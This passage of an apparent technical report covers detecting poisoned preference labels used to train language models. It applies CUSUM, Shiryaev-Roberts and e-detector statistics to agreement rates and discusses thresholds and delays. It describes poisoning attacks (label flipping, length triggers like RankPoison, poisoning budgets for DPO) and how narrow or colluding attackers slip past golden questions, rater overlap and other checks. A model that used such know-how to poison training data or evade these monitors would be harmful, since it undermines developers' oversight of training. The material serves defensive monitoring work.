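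These are scores, so they don't translate directly into an error rate for choices between two answers. The more important result for a monitor is that the more consistent half of annotators in PluriHarms rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half. Filtering out the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. A change in which annotators are working could therefore shift safety labels in one direction, much as an attack would. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so it would be hard to keep the mix of raters steady by screening them in advance.

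### Giving raters the same pairs

Rater agreement doesn't depend on a reward model. The company gives some pairs to two people and records the share $o$ on which they make the same choice. If an attacker flips labels at random, a match turns into a mismatch, or the reverse, when exactly one of the two labels is flipped. That happens with probability $f = 2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, so the new rate is

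$$o - f(2o-1)$$

If two honest labelers give the same label to a shared pair 75% of the time, poisoning 5% of labels lowers that rate by 4.75 points, to about 70%. This is more than twice the drop in the single-label agreement rate, because each shared pair has two chances of receiving a poisoned label. But every observation requires two labels. The method also fails if colluding accounts provide both labels for a pair, or if users judge answers in private conversations, where nobody else can label the same pair.

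Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, show how much labeling full overlap requires: they collected three to five independent judgments for each of about 40,000 items. Their weighted kappa was 0.89, much higher than the figures above, but they calculated it after keeping the three most similar judgments on each item and removing items where even those differed widely. A monitor should use the labels from before this kind of cleaning, because cleaning could remove poisoned labels along with honest outliers and hide the start of an attack.

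A company can also ask the same person twice. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare this with having an expert check a sample of an annotator's work. They assume that the annotator judges a share $\eta$ of pairs carefully and guesses on the rest. The two agreement rates are then

$$\text{with an expert: } \frac{1 + c\,\eta}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{with themselves: } \frac{1 + (1-\delta)\,\eta}{2}$$

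$c$ is close to one when the pairs are clear-cut and close to zero when they are near-ties, and $\delta/2$ is the chance that a careful person changes their answer. On near-ties, an expert agrees with a careful annotator only slightly more often than with a guesser. For three of the four datasets studied, even an ideal test would require inspecting 100 to 500 labels to identify someone who guesses on 10% or 20% of pairs. That is too many for an annotator who produces 1,000 labels a week.

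Asking a person to label the same pair twice detects guessing better than comparing their labels with an expert's, if careful people rarely change their minds. With $c = 0.4$ and $\delta = 0.2$, guessing on a fifth of pairs lowers agreement with an expert from 70% to 66%, and self-agreement from 90% to 82%. But the 68% repeat rate after three days would imply a $\delta$ of 0.64, and the advantage would disappear.

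Repeats are also a poor test for deliberate poisoning. Someone who always votes for the answer that praises a certain company will make the same choice both times and look more consistent than an honest rater. Repeats are better at catching careless work or random clicking, especially with per-rater monitoring, which a later section discusses.

### Questions with known answers

Some pairs have an answer that almost everyone accepts. Companies can mix these "golden questions" into ordinary work and track the share $g$ that raters get right. Flipping a random fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels changes this share to $g - \varepsilon(2g-1)$. If honest raters score 95%, flipping 5% of labels lowers the score to 90.5%. Because this drop is large and the score normally varies little, 500 labels on golden questions are about as informative about random flips as all 10,000 ordinary labels in the worked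 stream.

Liu, Cai and colleagues argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) that golden questions need answers that are known with certainty and must look like the rest of the work. Their method picks the pairs on which a reward model is most confident, which a person can then check. On most of the six preference datasets they tried, the reward model agreed with the recorded choice for more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth.

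A test of this idea used 90 annotators from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Each annotator judged which answer was safer in nine pairs, two of which were golden questions. Getting both golden questions right earned a bonus worth half the base fee. For half the annotators, the golden questions looked like any other pair. For the others, they included an instruction such as "Please select Response 1".

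| Type of golden question | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, both golden questions right | At least one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated good annotators from bad ones somewhat better, with a gap of 11 points instead of 7. With 45 people per group and seven pairs each, that difference could easily be due to chance. The other seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well golden questions predict behaviour on the close comparisons that make up much of a real stream.

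Known-answer questions take labelling time and add little to training, since the company already knows the answers. They also require the company to choose the pairs, which it can't do where visitors write their own prompts. An attacker with a narrow aim can answer them all honestly. Someone who wants a model to flatter a company has no reason to get an obvious safety question wrong, so $g$ stays at 95% throughout the attack. Reference pairs, which a later section uses to measure changes in the raters, don't need a right answer.

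### The win share of a fixed pair of models

If two unchanged models keep competing, the share of votes that one of them wins should stay roughly constant. Write $w$ for model A's share. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the votes on this pair come from an attacker who always supports A, the share becomes

$$w + \varepsilon(1-w)$$

For two evenly matched models, 5% poison moves the win rate from 50% to 52.5%. According to *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), about 260 direct votes between two related models, such as two versions from one developer, are enough to estimate their win rate to within 3 points. Estimating the win rate from their results against other opponents leaves an error of 2.5 points, regardless of the number of votes. The monitor therefore has to use direct votes, but 260 would be too few to distinguish a 2.5-point shift from noise.

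Direct votes between any two models accumulate slowly on a public leaderboard. With 20 models there are 190 pairs, and at Chatbot Arena's early-2024 pace an average pair would need 25 to 50 days to collect 260 votes. A company that trains a model on feedback has a different problem. To collect direct votes between versions, it must keep old ones running and show users answers that may be worse.

The win share is useful for detecting attacks that promote a particular model. It barely changes when an attack promotes an opinion, because both models may write the favoured answer equally often. Random flips move it towards 50%, so they don't change it when the two models are evenly matched.

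### Length, topic and other features of the winning answer

Each of the measures so far can miss an attack with a narrow aim. Side measures track a specific aim directly, such as how often the longer answer wins. If it normally wins 55% of the time and an attacker flips 5% of all labels from the shorter answer to the longer one, the share rises to 60%, an increase of ten daily standard deviations in the worked stream. The agreement rate might not fall at all, because a reward model that favors long answers would agree with many of the flipped labels. Companies that drop pairs with large length differences, as Meta does, need to measure this share before dropping those pairs.

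An attacker can make a length attack depend on a trigger. In a version of RankPoison that Wang and colleagues tied to the word "How", the poisoned model's answers were longer than the clean model's on 70% of prompts with that word and 54% of the others. Pooling all prompts would dilute the signal of such an attack, so a monitor would have to track length separately for different kinds of prompt.

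Topics can be monitored in a similar way. If the earlier attack that made flattery of a company win is spread over ten days of the worked stream, it adds 50 votes a day to 100 honest ones. This raises the flattering answer's win share from 30% to 53% and the number of labels on the subject by half. The calculation takes little compute once software has sorted prompts by topic, but it is hard to know which topics to watch.

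The method in *SAFER* could cover a broad theme without a list of topics. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a reward model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which people can interpret. The researchers identified 32 features related to safety and scored each pair by how much more strongly the chosen answer showed safe features than the rejected one. They then flipped the labels of the highest-scoring pairs as an attack, which damaged safety but left general chat ability almost intact. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its score, so the daily average should fall quickly under this attack, though nobody appears to have tried using it as a monitor.

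Some attacks rely on honest labels. In *The Alignment Illusion*, the attacker altered images so slightly that they looked normal, and ordinary annotators then supplied the label the attacker wanted. In a blind test, the majority of three people chose the intended image in 92% of pairs. Because raters agree on such pairs, checking for disagreement won't detect them. The best detector in the study measured how unusual the chosen image was and ignored the labels. It caught 24% of the poisoned pairs while flagging 5% of clean ones, but part of that success may only reflect the use of different image generators for the two sets. The attacker must be able to submit answers, so the risk is greater for datasets that accept outside contributions than for a service that shows users only its own model's answers.

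### Combining the measures

The table compares how two attacks affect one day of the worked stream, using the example figures above. The topic attack consists of the 50 extra votes for flattery, all against the favourite.

| Measure | Labels used per day | Shift from 5% random flips, in standard deviations | Shift from the topic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 10,000 | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Residual | 10,000 | 4.6 | 0.8 |
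| Rater agreement | 1,000 (500 pairs, two raters each) | 2.5 | About 0 |
| Known-answer accuracy | 500 | 4.6 | 0 |
| Win share of flattering answers on the topic | 100 to 150 | 0.4 | 6.2 |

The general measures detect random flips but mostly miss the topic attack, while the topic measure does the opposite. A company can reasonably compute matches and residuals for every label, since both take almost no computing time, and add known-answer questions where it controls which pairs people see. It can then track separate win shares for the few subjects on which manipulation would do the most harm. Covering every subject this way would be impractical because each additional measure adds false alarms.

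## Building the detector step by step

The agreement rate is the easiest of these measures to build a detector on, because every label is either a match or a mismatch. The test cases are two of the attacks already described, each of which flips 5% of the labels. The first flips only matches and lowers the rate from 70% to 65%, while the second flips labels at random and lowers it to 68%. The detector should quickly detect either drop while raising a false alarm only once per 100,000 honest labels on average.

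### Turning labels into evidence

Suppose the company knows both rates, 70% before the onset and 65% after it. A match is then slightly more probable before the onset, and a mismatch slightly more probable after it. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities measures how strongly a label points to an attack:

$$z_t = \begin{cases} \ln(0.65/0.70) = -0.074 & \text{if label } t \text{ matches} \\ \ln(0.35/0.30) = +0.154 & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

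Probabilities of independent labels multiply, so their logarithms add. If an attack could only have started at label $k$, the company would add up $z_k, z_{k+1}, \dots$ and raise the alarm once the total was large enough. Since it doesn't know $k$, CUSUM tries every possible $k$ and keeps the largest total:

$$S_t = \max_{1 \le k \le t+1} \; \sum_{i=k}^{t} z_i$$

The case $k = t+1$ is an empty sum, equal to zero, and stands for "no attack so far".

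This looks as if it requires the whole history of the stream, but Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, derive a shortcut. A new label adds the same amount to every total already running, so the largest one stays the largest. Only the empty sum can overtake it, and that happens when the largest total drops below zero. Therefore

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t), \qquad S_0 = 0$$

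and the alarm goes off when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. The computer has to remember a single number.

Without the restart at zero, honest labels would greatly delay the detection of a later attack. At a 70% agreement rate, the evidence averages −0.0056 per label, or about −56 a day. A month of honest labels would therefore leave the sum near −1,700, and an attack would take roughly another month to bring it back to zero.

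Here are ten labels, four of them mismatches.

| Label | Result | Evidence | Sum after the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Match | −0.074 | 0 (restart) |
| 2 | Mismatch | +0.154 | 0.154 |
| 3 | Match | −0.074 | 0.080 |
| 4 | Match | −0.074 | 0.006 |
| 5 | Match | −0.074 | 0 (restart) |
| 6 | Mismatch | +0.154 | 0.154 |
| 7 | Mismatch | +0.154 | 0.308 |
| 8 | Match | −0.074 | 0.234 |
| 9 | Mismatch | +0.154 | 0.388 |
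| 10 | Match | −0.074 | 0.314 |

The threshold for this case is about 6.35, so ten labels move the sum only slightly toward it. Even an unbroken run of mismatches would have to be 42 labels long to set off the alarm. Usually, a slight excess of mismatches over hundreds of labels sets it off. The sum tends to rise when the agreement rate is below 67.5%, the rate at which matches and mismatches cancel out, and to fall when it is above.

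### How much evidence a label carries

The KL divergence is the mean evidence per label. For a stream that agrees at rate $b$ after the onset and $a$ before it,

$$D(\text{after},\text{before}) = b \ln\frac{b}{a} + (1-b)\ln\frac{1-b}{1-a}$$

This is how fast the sum climbs during an attack, ignoring restarts. Swapping $a$ and $b$ gives $D(\text{before},\text{after})$, the rate at which honest labels pull the sum down. For small shifts, both are close to $(a-b)^2 / 2a(1-a)$, so halving the shift cuts the evidence per label to about a quarter. A fall to 65% yields 0.00578 per label, and a fall to 68% yields 0.00094, about a sixth as much.

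CUSUM dates from 1954, when the statistician E. S. Page proposed it for factory inspection. According to Veeravalli and Banerjee, Page wanted a practical scheme and did not set out to prove it optimal. Lorden supplied the first theory in 1971. Among all detectors with an average run length of at least $\gamma$, the shortest possible worst-case delay approaches

$$\frac{\ln \gamma}{D(\text{after},\text{before})}$$

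as $\gamma$ grows, and CUSUM achieves it. George Moustakides removed the "as $\gamma$ grows" in 1986, when he proved the exact optimality mentioned earlier.

Moustakides' result is a good reason to use CUSUM, but Lorden's formula greatly overestimates the detection delay here. With $\ln 100{,}000 = 11.5$, it gives about 1,990 labels for the fall to 65% and 12,200 for the fall to 68%.

### Threshold and delay for small shifts

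Two approximations work much better when each label carries little evidence:

$$\gamma \approx \frac{e^h - h - 1}{D(\text{before},\text{after})} \qquad\qquad \text{delay} \approx \frac{h + e^{-h} - 1}{D(\text{after},\text{before})}$$

Both follow from adding up the changes to the sum. Its value at the alarm, $h$, equals all the evidence from the labels plus all the lifts the sum received when it restarted at zero. During an attack, the lifts contribute $1 - e^{-h}$ on average, or just under one unit, so the labels must supply the remaining $h - 1 + e^{-h}$. Dividing that remainder by the evidence per label gives the delay. Honest labels pull the sum down, so it reaches $h$ only by chance, after a long series of restarts with lifts totalling $e^h - 1$ on average.

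For the fall to 65%, $\gamma$ times $D(\text{before},\text{after})$ is 563. Solving $e^h - h - 1 = 563$ gives $h \approx 6.35$, and the delay is $5.35 / 0.00578$, or about 925 labels. The table shows this calculation for both cases.

| | Fall to 65% | Fall to 68% |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from a match | −0.074 | −0.029 |
| Evidence from a mismatch | +0.154 | +0.065 |
| $D(\text{before},\text{after})$ | 0.00563 | 0.00093 |
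| $D(\text{after},\text{before})$ | 0.00578 | 0.00094 |
| Threshold $h$ | 6.35 | 4.59 |
| Detection delay | 925 labels | 3,830 labels |
| Poisoned labels by then, at $\varepsilon$ = 5% | 46 | 191 |
| Lorden's formula | 1,990 labels | 12,200 labels |

In the worked stream, the delays are just over two hours and just over nine hours. Both are well within the budget of 500 poisoned labels for a trigger attack on DPO. If the absolute number of poisoned labels is what matters, the limit is 212, and the fall to 68% leaves almost no margin.

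Lorden's formula overshoots because it effectively sets the threshold at $\ln \gamma$, or 11.5. The true threshold is close to $\ln(\gamma D)$, which is much lower when $D$ is small because the sum then moves slowly. In the 68% case, the evidence takes around 1,100 labels to add up to one unit, so 100,000 honest labels contain only about 93 separate opportunities for a false alarm, and a lower threshold is enough to guard against them. Lorden's theorem is still correct, since $\ln D$ becomes negligible next to $\ln \gamma$ as $\gamma$ grows. But for the fall to 68%, $\gamma$ would have to be about $10^{38}$ labels before his formula came within 10% of the actual delay.

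The same problem affects the bound in Wang and Xie's tutorial that CUSUM's delay is at least $h/D$. For the fall to 65%, the bound is 1,100 labels, but the delay is 925 because the restarts contribute nearly one of the 6.35 units needed to reach $h$. The bound holds only approximately, for large $h$.

Making false alarms rarer also adds proportionally more delay when the shift is small. Lorden's formula gave the earlier estimate that raising $\gamma$ to a million labels adds about a fifth to the delay. With the better approximations, the delay grows by 43%, to 1,320 labels, for the fall to 65%, and by 62%, to about 6,200 labels, for the fall to 68%.

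These averages assume the attack begins when the sum is at zero, which is the worst case. On honest labels the sum is usually higher, around one unit, which shortens the typical delay to about 840 labels for a fall to 65% and 3,300 for a fall to 68%. The standard deviation across runs is about 480 labels for the fall to 65% and 2,200 for the fall to 68%. The approximations also treat the sum as moving continuously, but it jumps slightly past the threshold, which adds about 20 labels to the delay at 65%.

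### When the size of the fall is unknown

The company can't know in advance what the agreement rate will be after an attack begins, so it has to tune CUSUM to a guess. The next table shows how much a wrong guess worsens detection when both detectors have an average run length of 100,000.

| CUSUM tuned for | Delay if the rate falls to 65% | Delay if the rate falls to 68% |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 925 | 5,500 |
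| 68% | 1,160 | 3,830 |

Tuning for the smaller fall in agreement is safer when the attack's strength is uncertain. It delays detection by 235 labels if the attack is stronger than assumed, whereas tuning for the larger fall delays detection by about 1,700 labels if the attack is weaker. At a 68% agreement rate, the score of the detector tuned for 65% drifts downwards on average, so the detector raises an alarm only after a chance run of mismatches.

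*Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model* (Lubenia and Banerjee, 2026) describes three standard ways to handle an unknown distribution after the change: estimate it, average over the possibilities, or prepare for the least favourable one. The paper's own method takes the third approach. For the agreement rate, that means choosing the smallest fall worth catching and tuning the detector for it. Any larger fall produces more mismatches and makes the sum rise faster, so 3,830 labels is an upper limit on the mean delay for every fall to 68% or below.

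They also consider a monitor that can take only one of several measurements at a time and has a limit on how often it may use each. It takes the most informative measurement while the sum is positive and switches to a less informative one, or to none, when the sum drops below zero. A company could similarly ask more known-answer questions whenever its CUSUM begins to rise.

Some falls in the agreement rate are too small to be worth tuning for. The rare-trigger attack from the earlier example lowers the rate only to 69.65%. A CUSUM tuned for that fall has a delay of about 31,000 labels, nearly a third of its average run length of 100,000, so an alarm from it would be weak evidence that anything had changed.

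**Several CUSUMs in parallel.** The company can run the detectors for 65% and 68% together and respond to whichever alarms first. Two detectors raise more false alarms than one, so each needs a higher threshold. Giving each an average run length of 200,000 labels keeps the combined figure at roughly 100,000 or above. The delays are then at most about 1,040 and 4,530 labels, between 13% and 18% longer than with a perfect guess. That seems worthwhile for two extra lines of code.

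The **generalized likelihood ratio** method searches over possible onsets and possible rates after the onset. For each starting point $k$, it estimates the new rate as the agreement rate since $k$ and calculates how much better that estimate fits the labels than 70% does. Wang and Xie note that the search generally can't use a simple recursion, so the work per label grows with the length of the stream, although a recent algorithm cuts this to the logarithm of the length for data as simple as matches and mismatches. Searching only a window of recent labels also limits the work, but the window must contain at least $(\ln \gamma)/D$ labels for the smallest fall of interest, which is 12,200 labels for a fall to 68%.

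An adaptive CUSUM estimates the new rate from recent labels and uses that estimate to score the next one. It can need much less memory than a full search when the change is large. Small falls are harder to handle because the estimate needs 2,100 labels to bring its standard error down to one percentage point. The detector could therefore spend much of a 3,830-label delay estimating the new rate.

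### Moving averages and Page-Hinkley

Many dashboards plot the daily agreement rate and flag any day below some limit. A limit of 69.4% would give a false alarm every ten days on average, the same as CUSUM, and would almost certainly detect a full day at 68%. But if the attack began at midnight, the alarm would come only after 10,000 labels, 500 of them poisoned. An attack that lowered the rate to 65% would take just as long to detect. Calculating the rate over shorter blocks of labels would detect large falls sooner but make small ones harder to detect.

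An exponentially weighted moving average avoids fixed blocks by giving recent labels more weight. With $d_t = 1$ for a mismatch and 0 for a match, the update is

$$Z_t = (1-\lambda) Z_{t-1} + \lambda d_t$$

and the alarm goes off when $Z_t$ is a set number of its own standard deviations above normal. Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, use this to monitor a classifier's errors, which form the same kind of yes-or-no stream. No simple formula links the alarm limit to the average run length, so they find suitable limits by simulation in advance and look them up while the monitor runs.

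The recommended $\lambda$ of 0.2 would be useless for the worked stream, because the resulting average is as noisy as an ordinary average of nine labels, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.001 reduces the standard deviation to one point, which makes a five-point fall easy to see. A well-chosen $\lambda$ can perform nearly as well as CUSUM, but the right choice depends on the size of the fall, which still has to be guessed.

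Software libraries often offer a detector called the Page-Hinkley test. It adds up how far each observation exceeds its normal mean plus a small allowance $\delta$, and alarms when the total has risen far enough above its lowest point so far. For mismatches, that distance follows

$$H_t = \max(0,\; H_{t-1} + d_t - 0.30 - \delta)$$

The Page-Hinkley test is CUSUM in different units. In the 65% case, the evidence from a label equals $0.228\,(d_t - 0.3247)$, so a Page-Hinkley test with $\delta = 0.0247$ and a threshold of 27.8 alarms at exactly the same label as CUSUM with $h = 6.35$. People often set $\delta$ and the threshold by trial and error, which is unnecessary because the target shift determines $\delta$ and the average run length determines the threshold. The two tests are equivalent only if the normal mean is fixed. Many implementations estimate it from the stream as they go, and then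 the two detectors can behave differently.

### Adding up the possible onsets

CUSUM keeps only the onset that best fits the labels. The Shiryaev-Roberts detector adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible onsets instead:

$$R_t = (1 + R_{t-1})\, e^{z_t}, \qquad R_0 = 0$$

It has to be slower than CUSUM by Lorden's measure, but not by much. At an average run length of 100,000, its delay is about 1,000 labels for the fall to 65% and 4,300 for the fall to 68%. Veeravalli and Banerjee add that it becomes optimal for large $\gamma$ under Moshe Pollak's less strict definition of delay, which averages over the labels before the onset instead of assuming the worst ones.

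More usefully, the threshold for $R_t$ needs no calibration. On honest labels, $R_t$ grows by exactly one per label on average, so if the alarm is set at $R_t \ge 100{,}000$, a false alarm takes at least 100,000 labels on average. The same argument holds under much weaker assumptions about the data.

### E-detectors

All the CUSUM thresholds above assume that honest labels are independent and match exactly 70% of the time. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, introduced a class of detectors that can do without such a detailed model. An e-detector is a running statistic $M_t$ that never goes negative, starts at zero, and satisfies

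$$\mathbb{E}[M_\tau] \le \mathbb{E}[\tau]$$

for every rule $\tau$ for stopping the stream, as long as no change has occurred. The rule may use all the labels seen so far. If the company stops at the first label $T$ where $M_T \ge \gamma$, then $\gamma \le \mathbb{E}[M_T] \le \mathbb{E}[T]$. So the average run length is at least $\gamma$, and that one line is the whole proof.

The detector can be pictured as a series of bets. With each label, a new gambler arrives with one coin and stakes everything on an attack being under way. A mismatch multiplies each gambler's money by $0.35/0.30 = 1.167$, and a match multiplies it by $0.65/0.70 = 0.929$. These bets are exactly fair at a 70% agreement rate and lose money on average above it. After $t$ honest labels, the gamblers have brought $t$ coins in total and hold at most $t$ on average. During an attack the bets become favourable, and the gamblers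 who arrived early win a lot of money.

The gamblers' total wealth is the e-detector that Shin and colleagues call e-SR, and it follows the Shiryaev-Roberts formula. The wealth of the richest gambler is e-CUSUM, and its logarithm equals the ordinary CUSUM sum whenever that sum is above zero. The richest gambler's wealth never exceeds the total, so the guarantee also holds for e-CUSUM.

The guarantee requires only that each honest label matches with a probability of at least 70%, given everything that came before. The probability can vary above 70%, and the labels can depend on one another. Shin and colleagues, for example, follow the wins and losses of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose chances varied with form and injuries. They assume only that the team's chance of winning each game was at most 49% before it improved. If the honest agreement rate is below 70%, the guarantee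 no longer holds, and the choice of alarm threshold has to allow for that.

How much delay the guarantee adds depends heavily on which version the company uses. For e-CUSUM, the guaranteed threshold is $h = \ln 100{,}000 = 11.5$, well above the calculated 4.59 for the fall to 68%. The delay rises from 3,830 labels to about 11,200, by which time 560 poisoned labels have arrived, exceeding the budget of 500. If the honest labels are independent with a 70% agreement rate, this detector gives a false alarm only once in 108 million labels, or every 29 years, far less often than the one every ten days that the company asked for.

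Shin and colleagues warn that the threshold can be very conservative for e-CUSUM. They recommend e-SR, which has the same guarantee at the same threshold and never alarms later than e-CUSUM. In the 68% case, e-SR's delay is about 4,300 labels, 215 of them poisoned, which is only 12% longer than the delay of a CUSUM whose threshold relies on the full model. A company that wants the guarantee should therefore use e-SR. e-CUSUM makes sense only with a threshold calibrated on good historical data.

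E-detectors can also handle a fall of unknown size, because the average of several e-detectors is itself an e-detector. Averaging an e-SR tuned for 65% with one tuned for 68% keeps the guarantee at $\gamma$. The average reaches $\gamma$ no later than either component reaches $2\gamma$, so the delay is at most about 1,120 labels for a fall to 65% and 5,000 for a fall to 68%. Taking the larger of the two instead would not, in general, preserve the guarantee. If the company can't name a range of plausible falls, it can use Shin and colleagues' method of adding components gradually, for which the computing time per label grows only with the logarithm of the stream's length.

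### Extensions from 2026

A detector can have a long average run length and still often raise false alarms early. For example, one that alarmed at the first label half the time, and otherwise waited 200,000 labels, would have an average run length of 100,000. Ramdas (2026) proves in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* that e-detectors can't behave like this, because their probability of a false alarm within the first $t$ labels is at most $t/\gamma$. In the worked stream, that is at most 10% on the first day. A similar limit holds if the company uses the labels to decide when to stop monitoring. Ramdas also proves the converse, that any detector with this stronger protection is an e-detector with a threshold.

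*Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) covers the case where the company knows only that the honest distribution belongs to some set. For large $\gamma$, the shortest possible delay then depends on the member of the set that most resembles the attack. If the company knew only that honest agreement is at least 69%, a fall to 68% would provide about a quarter as much evidence per label as it does against a 70% baseline, and the limiting delay would be four times as long. Ram and Ramdas also construct a detector that achieves the limiting delay for any measurement with known upper and lower bounds and a known bound on its honest mean. That would suit residuals, which always lie between −1 and 1 but have no simple distribution.

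Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, go further and don't specify either distribution, or even whether the measurement will rise or fall. Their detector considers every possible constant baseline, measures the evidence against each one, and raises an alarm only when the evidence is strong against all of them. A steady 68% doesn't count as a change, because 68% is one of the candidate baselines, but a move from 70% to 68% eventually produces strong evidence against every candidate. This could be useful for a new product with no trustworthy history, or for a win share that an attacker might push either way. The delay guarantees apply only if plenty of honest labels arrive before the onset, because a detector that sees poisoned labels from the start has no honest baseline to compare them with.

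*A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) establishes which changes a detector can find when labels are independent and early false alarms are subject to the $t/\gamma$ limit. Detection is possible only if there is a countable list of events, possibly infinite, such that each event involves a fixed number of labels and every attack makes at least one event more probable than any honest distribution does. For a fall to 68%, "at least 3,100 mismatches in 10,000 labels" is such an event. If the list exists, one e-detector can find every attack with a delay that grows only with the logarithm of $\gamma$. No such list exists for poisoned labels that match 70% of the time, so detecting them requires a different measurement.

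## Setting the alarm threshold when labels are noisy

The threshold of 4.59 for a fall to 68% comes from a formula that treats honest labels as independent and the 70% baseline as exactly right. Real labels satisfy neither assumption. If the estimated baseline is one percentage point too high, or if labels from the same rater are slightly correlated, false alarms can rise from one every ten days to one or two a day.

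### What an average run length promises

After each restart, CUSUM's sum climbs from zero and either reaches the threshold $h$ or falls back to zero. If honest labels are independent, each climb is a separate trial with the same small chance of ending in a false alarm. *Sequential Testing on Complex and High Dimensional Data Streams* (2026) shows that the number of climbs until a false alarm then follows a geometric distribution, like the number of rolls of a die until the first six. If the evidence is calculated from the correct probabilities, the chance that a climb reaches $h$ is at most $e^{-h}$, or about 1% for $h = 4.59$.

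The number of labels until a false alarm is nearly geometric too. Pollak and Tartakovsky (2007), in *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times*, prove this for high thresholds and check it on 100,000 simulated streams. In one case, CUSUM ran for an average of 200.4 observations before a false alarm, with a standard deviation of 199.0. Such close values are typical of waiting times with a constant risk. The approximation was already very good when the average was about 120 observations.

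So every label has roughly the same chance, $1/\gamma$, of setting off a false alarm, however long ago the last one was. The chance of at least one false alarm within $t$ labels is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^t \approx 1 - e^{-t/\gamma}$$

| Period in the worked stream | Labels | Chance of a false alarm at $\gamma$ = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Half a day | 5,000 | 5% |
| One day | 10,000 | 10% |
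| One week | 70,000 | 50% |
| Ten days | 100,000 | 63% |
| Thirty days | 300,000 | 95% |

The median wait for a false alarm is $\gamma \ln 2$, or about 69,000 labels. It is shorter than the mean because a few very long waits pull the mean up. A false alarm on the first day therefore doesn't prove that the threshold is too low. Two weeks without one don't show that it is high enough either, because a quarter of two-week periods have no false alarm even when the mean wait is $\gamma$.

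A company may find it easier to choose an acceptable probability of a false alarm and work out $\gamma$ from that. If it wants at most a 10% chance of a false alarm in thirty days, $\gamma$ has to be about 2.8 million labels. For the fall to 68%, this raises the threshold to 7.9 and the detection delay from 3,830 labels to about 7,300.

### A baseline estimated from too few labels

The company has to estimate the honest agreement rate from past labels. An estimate from 2,000 labels has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 2000}$, or about one percentage point, which is half the fall the detector is meant to catch.

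Working out the damage takes a formula for the average run length that doesn't assume a correct baseline. Suppose an honest label lowers the sum by $\mu$ on average, and the evidence per label has variance $\sigma^2$. If each label carries little evidence, then

$$\gamma \approx \frac{e^{\omega h} - \omega h - 1}{\omega \mu}, \qquad \omega = \frac{2\mu}{\sigma^2}$$

When the detector's assumptions are right, $\omega$ is one and this becomes the earlier formula. Pollak and Tartakovsky show that for high thresholds the run length grows in proportion to $e^{\omega h}$ for any sum that falls on average, so a small $\omega$ makes the run length much shorter at a given threshold.

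Suppose the company estimates the baseline at 71% when it is really 70%. A detector for a two-point fall then compares 71% with 69%. The true rate is halfway between them, so the evidence from matches and mismatches cancels and $\mu$ is almost zero. The formula reduces to $h^2/\sigma^2$. With $h = 4.61$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.0019$, that gives about 11,000 labels between false alarms, or roughly one false alarm a day.

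| Baseline estimate (truth: 70%) | Average run length | Delay if the rate falls to 68% |
|---|---|---|
| 69% | 3.4 million labels | 11,400 labels |
| 70% | 100,000 labels | 3,830 labels |
| 71% | 11,000 labels | 2,100 labels |

The company will notice if it overestimates the baseline, because the alarms keep coming. An underestimate is harder to notice, because the detector stays quiet and seems to be working well. But with a baseline of 69%, an attack that flips 5% of labels at random gets 570 poisoned labels into the data before the alarm, more than the budget of 500 for a trigger attack on DPO.

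Averaging run lengths over possible baselines hides the problem. Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, point out that a few unlucky underestimates produce very long run lengths, which dominate the average. Choosing a threshold to make that average correct can increase the number of companies that get too many false alarms. The company will use one baseline for months, so the run length given that baseline is the one that matters.

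This also resolves an apparent contradiction between two recent papers. *Sensor Monitoring Towards Industry 4.0* (2026) derives a geometric run length for its detector once the baseline sample is fixed. *Profile monitoring of random functions with Gaussian process basis expansions* (2025) shows that the run length isn't geometric when the alarm limit comes from a random reference sample, because false alarms at different times share the same error in the limit. Both results hold because the first applies to a company that has already collected its baseline, while the second covers all the baselines the company might have drawn.

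Gandy and Kvaløy propose raising the threshold to allow for error in the estimated baseline. The company draws new samples from its clean labels, with replacement, and re-estimates the baseline from each. It calculates how much the right threshold would have differed for each sample, then adds a margin large enough to cover the difference in 90% of them. The average run length is then at least $\gamma$ with a probability of about 90%. In their simulations, the extra delay in detection was modest.

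For preference labels, the extra delay depends heavily on the amount of clean data. The next table uses a normal approximation instead of resampling. The last column assumes the baseline estimate is exactly right.

| Labels used for the baseline | Standard error | Average run length if the estimate is one standard error too high | Delay for the fall to 68%, with the 90% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
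| 2,000 | 1.02 points | 11,000 | 33,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.46 points | 31,000 | 6,600 |
| 100,000 | 0.14 points | 67,000 | 4,400 |

The margin makes the detector useless with a baseline of 2,000 labels, but adds only about 15% to the detection delay with a baseline of ten days of labels. Collecting a larger baseline is therefore much better than compensating for a small one.

Factory guidelines for baseline size don't apply to human-feedback labels. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) recommends at least 100 groups of measurements, based on simulations of a production line. Gandy and Kvaløy found that estimating the mean from 1,000 observations still had a substantial effect when they were looking for a shift of one standard deviation. A two-percentage-point fall in the agreement rate is 4% of a single label's standard deviation,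 so detecting it requires a far more precise baseline.

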